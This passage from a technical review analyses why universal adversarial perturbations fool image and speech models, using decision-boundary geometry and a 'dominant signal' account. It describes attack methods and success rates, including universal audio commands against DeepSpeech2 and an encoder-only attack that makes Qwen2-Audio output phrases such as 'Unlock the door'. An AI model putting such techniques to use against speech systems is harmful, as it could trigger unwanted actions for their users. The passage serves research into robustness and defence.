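where W is the matrix that maps the input to the hidden layer and wₖ is the direction in which the network reads class k. The input x does not appear in the formula, so one perturbation is the best choice for every input in class j. To push all classes towards k, an attacker can replace wⱼ with the average direction of the other classes. If recognisers behaved like this, universal perturbations would be easy to find, and a perturbation computed on one utterance would often work on others.

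The transplant test by Lu and colleagues, in which every sound had the same target, contradicts the second prediction. This is probably because a recogniser's encoder is not linear. The overlaps between output directions are the same for every utterance, but the sound needed to push the encoder's vectors in a given direction depends on the speech it is added to. Superposition can explain why a recogniser has fixed weak directions, but not why one sound can push most utterances along them.

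It is also unclear how much overlap recognisers have. IBM's TurboCTC model chooses among 16,384 symbols, and its encoder vectors almost certainly have far fewer dimensions, so the symbols' directions must overlap. DeepSpeech chooses among only about thirty characters, so their directions need not overlap in its output layer. Universal perturbations still work on DeepSpeech, so any interference responsible for this probably occurs in earlier layers.

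The interference account has more trouble explaining what universal perturbations look like. Gorton and Lewis argue that adversarial perturbations look like noise because they activate many unrelated features that happen to overlap with the target. Park and colleagues found that targeted universal perturbations of images, when magnified, contain recognisable parts of the target class, such as a bird's head. This suggests that universal perturbations activate the target's own features more directly and rely less on interference. Researchers could test this for speech by counting the active features in a recogniser under both kinds of attack, at equal loudness. If this is right, the universal perturbation should activate fewer unrelated features than the per-example one.

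## Shared directions across the decision boundary

The same perturbation can change the output for most inputs only if the decision boundary lies in a similar position relative to most of them. According to the geometric account, different inputs share a small set of directions in which a small change crosses the boundary. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, but one group has looked for shared directions in a spoken-command classifier.

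### Collecting the shortest perturbations

The first step is to find the shortest perturbation r(x) that changes the model's output for an input x. Suppose a classifier scores every class, and the winning class leads a rival by m. Let w be the gradient of the rival's score minus the gradient of the winner's. Under the linear approximation, a perturbation r closes the gap when w·r ≥ m. The shortest one that does so, as Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, is

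r = (m / ‖w‖²) · w

If the lead is 2 and w has length 40, r(x) has length 0.05. Real networks are not linear, so the DeepFool algorithm takes this step towards the rival whose boundary seems nearest, recalculates, and repeats until the label changes. r(x) is perpendicular to the boundary because the shortest path to a surface meets it at a right angle, so its direction shows which way the boundary faces near x.

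Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed r(x) for many ImageNet photographs, rescaled each vector to length 1 and stacked the vectors in a matrix. They then applied singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD finds the direction that lines up best with all the vectors, as measured by the sum of squared inner products with them, then the best direction perpendicular to it, and so on. The singular value is the square root of that sum for each direction.

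The three vectors (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28) point in similar directions. Their squared horizontal components add up to 1 + 0.92 + 0.92 = 2.84, and their squared vertical components add up to 0.16. The singular values are the square roots of these sums, 1.69 and 0.40. The horizontal axis accounts for 95% of the squared total. If the vectors pointed in unrelated directions, the singular values would fall slowly because no axis would stand out. Squaring removes the signs, so a vector counts the same as its opposite.

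For the image network CaffeNet, the singular values fell quickly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the first 100 directions and added it to new photographs. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of them. Random vectors of the same length from the whole space fooled it on 10%, and a perturbation from their greedy algorithm fooled it on 85%.

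A rough calculation shows why restricting random noise to the subspace helps so much. A random vector of length L in n dimensions has a typical component of L/√n along any given direction. By one estimate, random noise must have a length of about 20,000 to fool CaffeNet on a typical photograph. In a space of about 150,000 dimensions, this implies that r(x), the smallest perturbation that fools the network, is only about 50 long. Random noise of length 2,000 has a typical component of about 5 along a given direction in the whole space, but 200 along one in the 100-dimensional subspace.

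If every r(x) lay entirely in the subspace, about 40% of photographs would receive the required push of 50 in the right direction. This is close to the measured 38% partly by luck, because the subspace contains only part of each r(x). The same calculation predicts almost no errors from unrestricted noise, but that noise fooled the network on 10% of photographs, presumably because some lie unusually close to a boundary.

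### A flat boundary

This calculation cannot give a result above 50%, however long the random vector v is. If a flat boundary lies on one side of an input and adding v moves the input towards it, subtracting v moves the input away. A random v is equally likely to point in either direction, so it moves half of the inputs away from the boundary.

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) proves which universal perturbations are possible when the decision boundary is flat and when it is curved. The paper was published in 2018 as *Robustness of Classifiers to Universal Perturbations*. For simplicity, it assumes that the shortest perturbation, r(x), has length 1 for every input, so its results are in multiples of that length.

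The flat model has two assumptions. Near each input, any step with a component of at least 1 along the line of r(x) must change the label when the attacker either adds or subtracts it. There must also be a subspace of m dimensions that contains at least a share c of the length of nearly every r(x). Then some v exists with

‖v‖ ≤ √(e·m) / (δ·c)

where e is about 2.718, such that adding or subtracting v changes the label for at least a share 1 − δ of inputs. To prove this, they draw v at random from the subspace and show that it works on each input with probability at least 1 − δ. Its average success over all inputs is then at least 1 − δ, so some particular v must do at least that well.

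With m = 100, c = 1 and δ = 0.2, the bound is 82 times the length of the shortest perturbation. Random noise would have to be about √150,000, or nearly 390, times that length. But the greedy algorithm fooled CaffeNet on 85% of photographs at about 40 times the shortest length, and it added the same vector to every photograph rather than choosing whether to add or subtract it. The upper bound is consistent with this result but does not explain why such a small perturbation works. The flat model works better for a linear classifier with L classes, where every r(x) lies in a subspace of L − 1 dimensions. For deep networks, the subspace typically needs more dimensions than there are classes.

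### A curved boundary

Curvature makes new directions useful to an attacker. In two dimensions, if the boundary is a horizontal line one unit above an input, a sideways step never reaches it. If the boundary is instead a circle of radius 5 centred 4 units below the input, the nearest boundary point is still one unit above, but a sideways step of 3 also reaches the boundary, because 3² + 4² = 5². With a gentler curve, a circle of radius 13 centred 12 units below the input, the sideways step has to be 5.

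A second input has its nearest boundary point one unit below it, on a circle of radius 5 that curves around it as the first input's boundary does. An upward step of just over 1 fools the classifier on the first input but moves the second away from its nearest boundary point. An upward step would have to be 9 units long to fool the classifier on both. A sideways step of just over 3, in either direction, fools it on both. The two inputs therefore share a fairly short universal perturbation, even though their shortest individual perturbations point in opposite directions.

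A boundary that bends around the input in this way is positively curved. The curved model assumes a subspace of m dimensions in which this happens for nearly every input. For all but a share β of the directions v in the subspace, the boundary in the plane of r(x) and v must have a curvature of at least κ. Then a single v exists with

‖v‖ ≤ √(2·ln(2/δ) / m) · (1/κ) + 1/√κ

that changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of inputs.

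In the formula for the boundary, a circle of radius R has κ = 1/(2R), so the circle of radius 5 has κ = 0.1. The second term is then 3.2, close to the sideways step of 3. The first term allows for a random v that points partly away from the nearest boundary point. With m = 100 and δ = 0.2, it adds 2.1, for a total of 5.3, compared with 82 in the flat model. The curvature in this example is invented, so 5.3 is not an estimate for any real network. A larger shared subspace weakens the guarantee if the boundary is flat but strengthens it if the boundary is curved.

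Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the curved model on LeNet, a small network for CIFAR-10 photographs. They measured curvature around 100 training images and kept the directions with the highest average curvature. The boundary was also positively curved in most of these directions around new images. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length that random noise needs. The greedy algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the subspace of shortest perturbations did worse than either.

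Perturbations from the greedy algorithm also lie along directions in which the decision boundary curves strongly, although the algorithm never measures curvature. The subspace of these directions contains many nearly perpendicular universal perturbations, which helps explain why retraining a network on ten of them gave little protection.

Many image networks are piecewise linear, so their decision boundaries consist of flat facets. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) explain in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that curvature measurements compare gradients at nearby points and so describe a smooth approximation of the boundary.

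Others find the assumptions demanding. Tsuzuku and Sato call them strong, and Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, object that they are hard to verify, because they concern the nearest boundary point of every input. Dohmatob and colleagues prove a result for two-class models that depends on quantities they can estimate from held-out data. Let f(x) be the model's score, with the boundary at f(x) = 0. They estimate the distance to the boundary as

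margin(x) = f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖

and measure how much of each gradient's length lies in a given subspace. If the gradients are strong, mostly lie in the subspace and do not turn too quickly, perturbations within the subspace fool the model on most inputs with small margins. Positive curvature is unnecessary. The two theories are compatible, since each gives conditions that are sufficient for an attack to succeed.

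Dohmatob and colleagues let the attacker choose a different perturbation for each input from a small shared subspace. Even if that subspace has only one dimension, the attacker can push different inputs in opposite directions. A small shared subspace therefore makes per-example attacks easier to find but does not guarantee that one fixed perturbation works on most inputs.

They do prove that universal perturbations exist in a special case, where one class occupies a bounded region and its inputs are spread evenly over it. A random vector about √d times shorter than a typical input then fools the model on almost all of those inputs. For one second of audio, this vector would be noise about 42 dB below the speech. Xie and colleagues found that white noise with more than a hundred times as much energy hardly affected wav2vec 2.0, so this special case does not describe speech.

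### The directions a network uses to classify

The curved directions might be an accidental weakness, or the network might need them. Jetley and colleagues studied their role in ordinary classification. For each class, they used DeepFool to move images of other classes to that class's boundary, averaged the curvature there and ranked the directions by it.

Moving images along the most positively curved direction raised the score of the class, whichever way they moved. Moving along negatively curved directions lowered the score, and flat directions had almost no effect. In one CIFAR-10 network, a faint pattern of diamond stripes turned a deer into a "frog", and it worked on other images too. When they plotted the class score against the size of the step, the curves for different images had almost the same shape and differed mainly in height. The score is therefore roughly a sum:

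score(x) ≈ G(component of x along the direction) + H(the rest of x)

The rest of the image hardly affects what a step in this direction does, which is exactly the property a universal perturbation needs.

Jetley and colleagues then kept only the images' components along selected directions. A relatively small number of the most curved directions was often enough for the network to classify most images as before, while the flattest directions were much less useful. Both per-example and universal perturbations were concentrated in the directions most useful for classification.

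If accuracy and vulnerability depend on the same directions, a defence that removes those directions should also reduce accuracy. To test this, Jetley and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs from 227 to 200 pixels on a side, enlarged them again and gave them to the network AlexNet. Its accuracy fell from 57.8% to 55.8%. DeepFool perturbations computed without the resizing changed 33% of labels, down from 100%. Making the perturbations ten times larger, still only about 2% of the image's norm, raised this to 98%. Shrinking the photographs to 100 pixels lowered accuracy to 48.1%, and the enlarged perturbations still changed 88% of labels.

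These results count against one version of the overfitting account. In the most vulnerable directions, the networks were almost equally accurate on training and test images, and accuracy differed noticeably only in less important directions. The theory of non-robust features fits the results much better, since the vulnerable directions help the network classify new images.

Shared directions are harder to reconcile with the relabelling experiment of Park and colleagues, in which a new network trained on universal perturbations learned very little about clean photographs. This may be because a network uses many directions for each class, and a universal perturbation contains only a few of them.

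### Spoken commands in three representations

Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) repeated the SVD experiment on speech in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. Their model assigns a one-second recording to one of twelve classes: ten command words such as "yes", "left" and "stop", plus "silence" and "unknown". It converts the recording's 16,000 samples into a spectrogram of 99 frames with 257 frequencies each, then into 99 frames of 40 MFCCs. A small network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer classifies the result. The model classified 85.5% of the test recordings correctly.

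They used DeepFool to compute a short waveform perturbation v for each recording x. They then recorded how it changed the features,

g(x + v) − g(x)

where g is the conversion to either a spectrogram or MFCCs. This gave three versions of every perturbation. They did the same with random waveform noise and, as a further control, drew random vectors directly in the spectrogram and MFCC spaces.

After applying SVD to each set, they scaled the singular values to lie between 0 and 1 and fitted an exponential curve. A larger decay factor means that the values fall faster, so fewer directions stand out:

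| Representation | DeepFool perturbations | Random waveform noise | Random vectors drawn in that space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 0.9 | 0.3 | same as waveform noise |
| Spectrogram | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| MFCCs | 7.6 | about 1,000 | 0.5 |

For waveforms, the singular values of the DeepFool perturbations fell almost in a straight line, so no small set of directions stood out. This supports the earlier argument that phase differences between recordings make their gradients agree little sample by sample. Spectrograms discard phase, so perturbations with similar effects look more alike in them.

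In the table, random noise also looks low-dimensional after conversion to MFCCs, even more so than the DeepFool perturbations. This is probably because MFCCs use a logarithmic scale, on which faint noise mostly changes the quiet frequency bands, and many recordings are quiet in the same places. The conversion therefore makes very different sounds look alike, whether or not they affect the classifier. Vadillo and colleagues acknowledge that the fast decay alone may not be informative about the decision boundary.

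Using the directions in an attack gives better evidence. Each attack added a random mixture of the first N DeepFool singular directions, scaled to a length of 100, to the MFCCs of the test recordings. With N up to 100, these mixtures fooled the classifier on about 48% of recordings on average, compared with 17% for mixtures of the same length made from the directions of random noise. The classifier is therefore more sensitive to the DeepFool directions than to the noise directions.

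The advantage almost disappeared with more directions, and the rate was about 18% at N = 500. The first 100 directions in a mixture of 500 receive only a fifth of the energy on average, so the result implies that the other 400 contribute little. The weakness is concentrated in a small part of the 3,960-dimensional MFCC space.

The 48% comes from 100 mixtures for each N, but these mixtures were not very varied. Vadillo and colleagues drew every coefficient between 0 and 1, and with no negative coefficients, any two mixtures point in fairly similar directions, with a typical normalised inner product of 0.75. Their test of single directions avoids this problem. In the published version, they report that the first 50 DeepFool directions, added one at a time, fooled the classifier on 56.3% of recordings on average, compared with 18.7% for the first 50 noise directions. When the DeepFool directions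 caused an error, the classifier usually chose "left" or "unknown".

The attack adds a fixed vector to the MFCCs, so these figures are not success rates for a universal sound. A fixed sound changes the MFCCs of each recording differently, and some MFCC changes may not correspond to any sound. Vadillo and colleagues also computed ten ordinary universal perturbations on the waveform, which changed the MFCCs by about the same amount (the median length of the change was 100). These fooled the classifier on 38% of recordings on average, and the best one fooled it on 46%. The perturbations were very quiet, averaging about 0.0008 of the maximum amplitude.

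### From twelve classes to a transcript

A command classifier is much simpler than a speech recogniser. Its recordings all have the same length and usually contain one word, and a wrong label is a complete failure. For a recogniser, the smallest perturbation may change only one letter, and that letter might come half a second into one utterance and three seconds into another. SVD would then treat two similar perturbations as unrelated because they occur at different times.

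To be useful, a repeat of the experiment on a speech recogniser would need two changes. It should use the smallest perturbations that push the character error rate above a threshold such as 50%, so that they damage the whole transcript. It should also compare spectra over short windows, so that similar sounds match even when they occur at different times.

An argument from image classifiers that adversarial perturbations are low-dimensional also fails for speech recognisers. Under the linear approximation, the shortest perturbation for one input is a combination of score gradients, so it lies in a space with at most as many dimensions as there are classes. Liu, Shi and colleagues use this to argue that adversarial perturbations are inherently low-dimensional. IBM's TurboCTC produces about 200,000 symbol scores per second of audio, which contains only 16,000 samples, so for this recogniser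 the argument does not limit the dimension of the perturbations.

Even for the command classifier, the limit applies to each recording separately. One recording's perturbation may lie in an 11-dimensional space, but the spaces for 2,000 recordings, if unrelated, could together fill all 16,000 dimensions of the waveform. Evidence that recordings share directions therefore has to come from comparing different inputs, as Vadillo and colleagues did.

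If v is a universal perturbation against a full recogniser that starts from a spectrogram or MFCCs, −v should succeed about as often. This follows from the recogniser's design, without a new experiment. Inverting a waveform leaves the energy in every frequency band unchanged, so the recogniser gives x − v exactly the same transcript as −x + v. The inverted recording −x is an ordinary recording and sounds the same as x to a listener, so v should work on it about as often as on x. Jetley and colleagues suggest that image networks often respond alike to a pattern and its negative because real objects can be lighter or darker than their background.

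If each utterance had only a single flat boundary nearby, v and −v could not both succeed on it, so neither could have a success rate much above 50%. Neekhara and colleagues reached 89% on DeepSpeech, which uses MFCCs as its input features. For many utterances, then, both v and −v must produce a badly wrong transcript. Either the boundary curves around the utterance or separate boundaries lie on both sides, which is quite possible for a model with so many outputs.

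The spectrogram itself adds some curvature. The linear approximation ignores the perturbation's own energy in each frequency band. This energy is the same for every recording, and it is the same for v and −v, just as the sideways step works in both directions.

### What the account says about per-example attacks

The geometric account starts with the shortest adversarial perturbation for each input, r(x), so it assumes that per-example attacks succeed. It does not explain why r(x) is so short. Possible explanations include the accumulation of small changes in a nearly linear model and the model's reliance on fragile features.

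A shared subspace helps explain why a perturbation made for one utterance rarely works on others. Suppose the shortest perturbations for different utterances all lie in a shared subspace of 100 dimensions but are otherwise unrelated. Each then typically has a component of only a tenth of its length along another. To fool the recogniser on a second utterance, a perturbation would have to be about ten times larger, or 20 dB louder, and even then it would point the wrong way half the time. Lu and colleagues applied their perturbations to other utterances without making them louder, so on this account it is unsurprising that the perturbations failed.

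Jetley and colleagues found that SVD of per-example DeepFool perturbations identifies nearly the same useful directions as measuring curvature does. In the curved model, however, the two attacks may also use different directions. In the example on paper, the per-example attacker goes straight up, while the universal attacker goes sideways.

The circle of radius 5 shows how both can be true. At the boundary point reached by the sideways step of 3, the perpendicular to the boundary goes 3 units sideways for every 4 units up, instead of straight up. The shortest perturbation for an input just inside the boundary at that point follows this perpendicular, so its sideways component is 60% of its length. The perpendicular tilts most quickly along the boundary's most curved directions, so the shortest perturbations of many different inputs have components along some of these directions, which SVD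 can find.

If speech recognisers behave the same way, per-example perturbations should already partly overlap with a universal one. Researchers could test this by computing the first 100 MFCC directions on one set of utterances and measuring how much of the energy of per-example perturbations for other utterances lies in them. They would need random noise of the same loudness as a control, because it also looks low-dimensional in MFCCs.

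## The perturbation as a signal that outweighs the speech

Zhang and colleagues treat a perturbation as an input in its own right, whereas the geometric account treats it as a step away from an input. They argue that a universal perturbation has features of its own, to which the network responds strongly, and that the image it is added to influences the output no more than noise usually does. If the same is true of speech recognition, the recogniser transcribes the perturbation, and the original speech acts as background noise.

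### Comparing the output scores

Zhang and colleagues treat an ImageNet classifier's 1,000 class scores as a record of the features it has detected. They run the classifier on an image a, a perturbation b and the sum a + b, then correlate the scores for the sum with the scores for a and for b separately. A correlation of 1 means that the two lists of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The input with the higher correlation contributes more to the scores for the sum.

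They first tried the method on pairs of ordinary photographs. In one pair, the network's scores for the sum of the two photographs had a correlation of 0.88 with its scores for the first and 0.19 with its scores for the second, and it gave the sum the first photograph's label, "wood rabbit". Among 1,000 random pairs, 445 sums received the label of one of their two photographs, and 96% of the time it was the photograph with the higher correlation. The other 555 sums received neither label. Their two correlations were closer together, averaging 0.63 and 0.33, compared with 0.74 and 0.27 for the sums that did receive one of the labels.

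When random noise is added to an image, the model's scores still depend mainly on the image. With noise whose standard deviation was a tenth of the pixel range, the scores for the noisy image had a correlation of 0.91 with those for the clean one. When a universal perturbation with the target "sea lion" was added instead, the scores followed those for the perturbation alone and were almost unrelated to those for the clean image. An untargeted universal perturbation also outweighed the image, but less clearly.

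Per-example perturbations looked like noise in this test. The network's scores for the perturbation alone had little in common with its scores for the perturbed image. The scores for the original image correlated more strongly with those for the perturbed image, yet the network still misclassified the perturbed image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a per-example perturbation forms features of the target class only in combination with its own image.

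The measure counts all 1,000 scores equally, so a large change to one score can have little effect on it. Suppose that the scores of the image and the perturbation add up, that the image's scores have a standard deviation of 2, and that the perturbation raises the target's score by 20 and leaves the others unchanged. The label changes, but the correlation with the sum is 0.95 for the image and only 0.30 for the perturbation. A perturbation can therefore decide the label and still look like noise by this measure. This may explain part of the contrast between the two attacks, but probably not all of it, since the universal attack also aimed only at the target's score and still changed the whole list. A more direct test would be to check which label the network gives to a per-example perturbation alone.

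The perturbation seems to take over gradually as the signal passes through the network. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, turned each layer's activity into a probability distribution over its neurons and calculated the entropy, which is low when a few neurons dominate. In the early layers, photographs with a targeted universal perturbation had about the same entropy as clean ones. In the deep layers, their entropy was clearly lower and close to that of the perturbation alone. The pattern was similar in seven image networks. This is only indirect evidence that the perturbation takes over, because two inputs can have the same entropy while activating different neurons.

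If images are only noise to the perturbation, the choice of images used to compute it should hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted perturbations for GoogLeNet from ImageNet photographs and from three unrelated collections of objects and scenes. Whichever collection was used, the perturbations made GoogLeNet classify 59% to 60% of ImageNet test photographs as the target class. But perturbations computed on plain white images or random noise were less effective. Photographs are evidently a particular kind of noise, with edges and textures that a universal perturbation has to work despite.

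### Sounds that a recogniser transcribes as the target

For speech, the simplest test is to transcribe the perturbation without a carrier. The universal commands for DeepSpeech2 pass this test, since even the first 60% of one yields the full command. The rest apparently suppresses any further text.

The search for these sounds also fits this account. The attacker began with one carrier and added another each time the sound worked on all the current ones, up to 150. The number of search steps per new carrier rose at first, then began to fall at around 20 carriers. The fall makes sense if the sound had become such a robust signal that a new carrier was just more noise. If every carrier had required its own adjustment, each addition should have made the search harder.

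Part of that robustness came from loudness. *CommanderUAP* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that these sounds succeeded about 99% of the time when the search ignored loudness, and 54% of the time on average once the search had lowered their peak level.

A spoken command would normally survive a short room echo, but most of the quieter sounds stopped working reliably under a simulated echo that faded by 60 dB within a fifth of a second. They withstood echo only when the attacker included it in the search, and they then had to be much louder. DeepSpeech2 may transcribe such a sound as "power off", but the sound is robust mainly to the kinds of disturbance present during the search.

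Lu and colleagues report that their perturbations for an attention model contain sounds phonetically similar to the target phrase, though they give no measurement of this and their perturbations could be loud. The similarity raises the possibility that a targeted universal perturbation is partly a faint voice saying the target phrase. A good control would be to mix in an ordinary recording of the phrase at the same level. If the recording rarely worked, the perturbation would have to contain something more effective than speech.

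No comparable test exists for per-example perturbations of speech, but there is a reason to expect a different result. If Carlini and Wagner are right that their attack keeps the sounds that already fit the target, the carrier supplies part of the phrase, and the perturbation alone would be transcribed as fragments of the phrase or as nothing. That result would be the speech version of Zhang and colleagues' claim that per-example perturbations form features only together with their input. Transcribing a few hundred of these perturbations without their carriers would be an easy way to test this.

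### Dominant classes

Untargeted universal perturbations tend to push most of the inputs they fool into one class, called the dominant class, even though any wrong answer would count as a success. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first noticed this in images, and Vadillo and colleagues studied it in their spoken command classifier.

In nine of the ten runs that produced the universal perturbations, more than 90% of the errors were predictions of "left" or "unknown", and in five of those nine, "left" alone accounted for more than 85%. In the tenth run, 92% of the errors were predictions of "up". When the search could not move towards "left", "unknown" dominated in nine of ten runs. When it could not move towards "left" or "unknown", "up" dominated in seven runs, "right" in two and "go" in one.

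These restrictions weakened the attack only slightly. The average share of recordings on which it fooled the model fell from 37.9% to 34.9% with one class ruled out and to 33.8% with two. So the tendency to favour a single class is stronger than the preference for any particular one. Favouring a single class also limits the attack, because a sound that pushes everything towards "left" almost never fools the model on recordings of the word "left".

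Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that dominant classes might occupy larger regions of the input space. Vadillo and colleagues tested this by drawing a million random inputs, with each audio sample anywhere between the lowest and highest possible value. The classifier labelled all of them "silence", which was never a dominant class. With 95% confidence, the other eleven classes together fill less than about three millionths of the space.

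This rules out the literal version of the hypothesis. But random inputs of this kind are all loud hiss, so the result does not apply to the space around speech, where "left" could still have an unusually large region. Another result from Vadillo and colleagues makes that less likely. When they tested single directions, "left" and "unknown" together received more than half of the errors for 84% of the 50 strongest DeepFool directions, but for only 32% of the 50 strongest noise directions. If these two classes took up most of the space near speech, noise directions should have led to them about as often as DeepFool directions did.

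Vadillo and colleagues' explanation is similar to Zhang and colleagues'. They found that the classifier confidently assigns a universal perturbation, without any speech, to its dominant class. During the first pass of the search, this confidence had an average correlation of 0.79 with the share of recordings fooled. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both quantities tend to rise as the search proceeds and would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Comparing many finished perturbations would be more informative.

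A further experiment by Vadillo and colleagues gives much better evidence. Without using any speech recordings, they started with random noise and adjusted it until the classifier was as confident as possible that the sound alone belonged to a chosen class. They made 100 such sounds for each of the twelve classes, under the same size limit as before, and added them to speech.

| Sound | Share of recordings fooled, on average |
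|---|---|
| Ordinary universal perturbation | 37.9% |
| Optimised to be classified as "left" | 32.6% |
| Optimised to be classified as "unknown" | 30.3% |
| Optimised to be classified as "up" | 25.5% |
| Optimised to be classified as "silence" | 17.9% |
| Optimised to be classified as "yes" | 16.9% |

In 83% to 96% of the errors, the classifier chose the class for which the sound was optimised. The "left" sounds fooled 86% as many recordings as the ordinary perturbations did, although they were optimised without carrier recordings. For this classifier, then, a universal perturbation works mainly by being a strong signal for some class. Even so, the ordinary perturbations did not fool the classifier on about 62% of recordings, so the speech usually still outweighed the sound.

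It remains unclear why the classifier is so sensitive to "left". *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) offers a general reason why one perturbation can affect many images alike. Late in training, the features in a network's last hidden layer become nearly identical for all images of a class, a phenomenon called neural collapse. Ye and colleagues consider this loss of variety the essential reason that universal perturbations exist.

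Ye and colleagues built an attack that pushes these features away from their original direction without specifying a new one. The features of different images still gathered around a single new direction, and the attack fooled six convolutional networks on 92% to 98% of ImageNet photographs. But neural collapse explains less of this than they suggest. It makes the features of images in the same class alike and leaves different classes apart, so at most it explains why one perturbation works on a whole class. Even within a class, the same perturbation can affect two images with the same features differently, because collapse concerns the features themselves and not how they change with the input.

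### Patches and shifts

A signal with features of its own should remain recognizable after being cut up or moved, as a photograph of a bird does. Park and colleagues tested both changes on targeted perturbations of images.

Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches of 80 × 80 pixels from a universal perturbation and measured how often each patch alone pushed images to the target class. The most effective patches were those where people could recognise part of the target, such as a bird. This was still true when the patches were scaled up to the same overall magnitude, so the recognisable patches did not work better just because they were stronger. However, an adversarially trained network did not respond to the perturbation or to any of the patches they tested, however much they amplified them, because the signal works only on networks that rely on fragile features.

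In the second test, they shifted the perturbations horizontally and vertically, wrapping whatever left one edge around to the opposite edge. Per-example perturbations fell to a 10% success rate, the same as guessing, once the shift exceeded eight pixels. Universal perturbations kept some of their effect even after larger shifts.

Park and colleagues did not use shifted images in the search, but they give an argument for why the perturbation tolerates shifts anyway. Let x be a photograph, T a shift and v a universal perturbation. The shifted photograph T(x) is still an ordinary photograph, so v should work on it. If shifting an input doesn't change the label the network gives it, then T(x) + v gets the same label as x + T⁻¹(v), where the photograph is back in place and the perturbation has moved instead. The moved perturbation therefore works on x. The same reasoning applies to any change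 that turns ordinary inputs into other ordinary inputs.

In audio, the argument should hold for very small shifts. Such a shift changes the sound's phase, which could ruin a per-example perturbation that depends on the exact waveform of the speech it is added to. A universal perturbation is already combined with speech at every possible phase across different recordings, so the shift should not weaken it.

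The argument may not hold for larger shifts. It assumes that speech begins at varying times, but in many collections speech begins soon after the recording starts, and a universal perturbation could depend on that. In the universal commands for DeepSpeech2, the phrase also comes first and the suppressing part follows. If the sound starts a second late, it leaves the first second of speech unchanged, and DeepSpeech2 may transcribe it.

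The evidence from speech does not show whether perturbations have this tolerance when they aren't designed for it. *CommanderUAP* reviews two attacks whose sounds work at different times in a recording. One uses targeted sounds shorter than a second, and the other, SpecPatch, succeeded more than 90% of the time on ten commands. Both were designed to work regardless of timing, so their success is weak evidence about ordinary universal perturbations. One could test this by taking a perturbation like the one Neekhara and colleagues computed for DeepSpeech, delaying it by 5, 50 and 500 milliseconds, and measuring the success rate at each delay.

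### Pushing an encoder towards a phrase

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, turned the idea of a dominant signal into an attack. Their model, Qwen2-Audio, is a language model that receives audio through a Whisper encoder. For each target phrase, they synthesised a recording of the phrase and stored the encoder's output for it, a vector h*ₜ at each time step t. They then looked for one perturbation v that would bring the encoder's output for any carrier x close to the stored one:

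minimise over v: the average over x and t of 1 − cos(hₜ(x + v), h*ₜ)

The cosine compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The search used only the encoder, not the language model. It limited v to 2% of the maximum amplitude, or about −25 dB relative to an utterance that peaks at 12,000.

Ziv and colleagues computed the perturbations on LibriSpeech and tested them on 1,000 new recordings from each of three collections. They counted an attack as successful only if the model output exactly the target phrase, though for "Hey Qwen" they also accepted common alternative spellings.

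| Test recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone-style speech in three accents | 78.1% | 97.7% | 92.0% |
| LibriSpeech test-other | 79.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| One-second commands | 61.0% | 85.5% | 93.6% |
| Average of the three | 72.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% |

Random noise under the same limit never produced a target phrase. But the synthesised phrase at the same faint level would be a more informative control, as it would for the perturbations of Lu and colleagues.

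The success rates are good evidence that one fairly quiet sound can outweigh most speech inside an encoder. The language model gets all its information about the audio from the encoder's output, so that output must have resembled the target phrase closely enough to hide what the carrier said. But Ziv and colleagues designed their attack to have this effect on the encoder's output. An ordinary universal attack targets only the final text and might produce it in another way. One could check whether it has the same effect by comparing the encoder's output for an attacked recording with its outputs for the carrier alone and the perturbation alone, which would be the speech version of Zhang and colleagues' method.

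### An explanation or a new description?

For targeted attacks, part of the claim follows from the definition of universality. If one perturbation makes a network give nearly every input the same output, that output cannot depend much on the input. A low correlation between the scores for the image alone and those for the image plus the perturbation is therefore largely a restatement of the attack's success.

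Two other findings go beyond what the definition of universality implies. DeepSpeech2 transcribes the universal commands on their own, although an attack could succeed on every real recording and still do nothing in silence, which is not among the carriers. Vadillo and colleagues' sounds are more informative still, because they show that an attacker can find a fairly effective universal perturbation without any carriers.

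The account does not explain why such a faint signal has such a strong effect. Saying that a classifier is highly sensitive to the features of "left" only restates the observation. The reason might be, for example, that many small changes add up in a nearly linear model, or that the model learned to use fragile patterns. The signal also need not be useful for classification, since networks that learned from universal perturbations in the relabelling experiment did poorly on clean photographs.

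Most input features for speech recognition use a logarithmic scale, which magnifies a faint sound wherever the speech is even quieter. This may partly explain why a universal perturbation can outweigh the speech. If so, steady background noise in a recording should offer some protection, because it fills the gaps where the perturbation would otherwise be the loudest sound.

Untargeted attacks on transcripts fit the account less well. Zhang and colleagues found weaker dominance for untargeted perturbations of images, and transcripts don't fall into a small set of classes, one of which could dominate. In Lu and colleagues' untargeted attack, the word error rate of the CTC model reached 106% on test-clean and 121% on test-other. Rates above 100% mean that the transcripts contained extra words, as one would expect if the perturbation produced text of its own. But a disrupted recogniser might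 also add words at random. The attention model's transcripts also often kept some of the original words, so the perturbation did not always outweigh the speech.

One could distinguish the two possibilities by transcribing an untargeted perturbation alone and checking whether its words appear in the transcripts of many perturbed carriers. If they do, the perturbation is a signal in Zhang and colleagues' sense. If the transcripts instead contain different nonsense for every carrier, the perturbation works by disrupting the speech, and a theory of dominant features does not explain it.

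Prepended perturbations pose another problem because they never overlap the speech. A prepended sound may well contain the words "thank you", but this does not explain why an attention model leaves out the clear speech that follows. The exception is a sound that also marks the end of the text, as one learned for Whisper does.

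## How the decoder turns a local disturbance into a general failure

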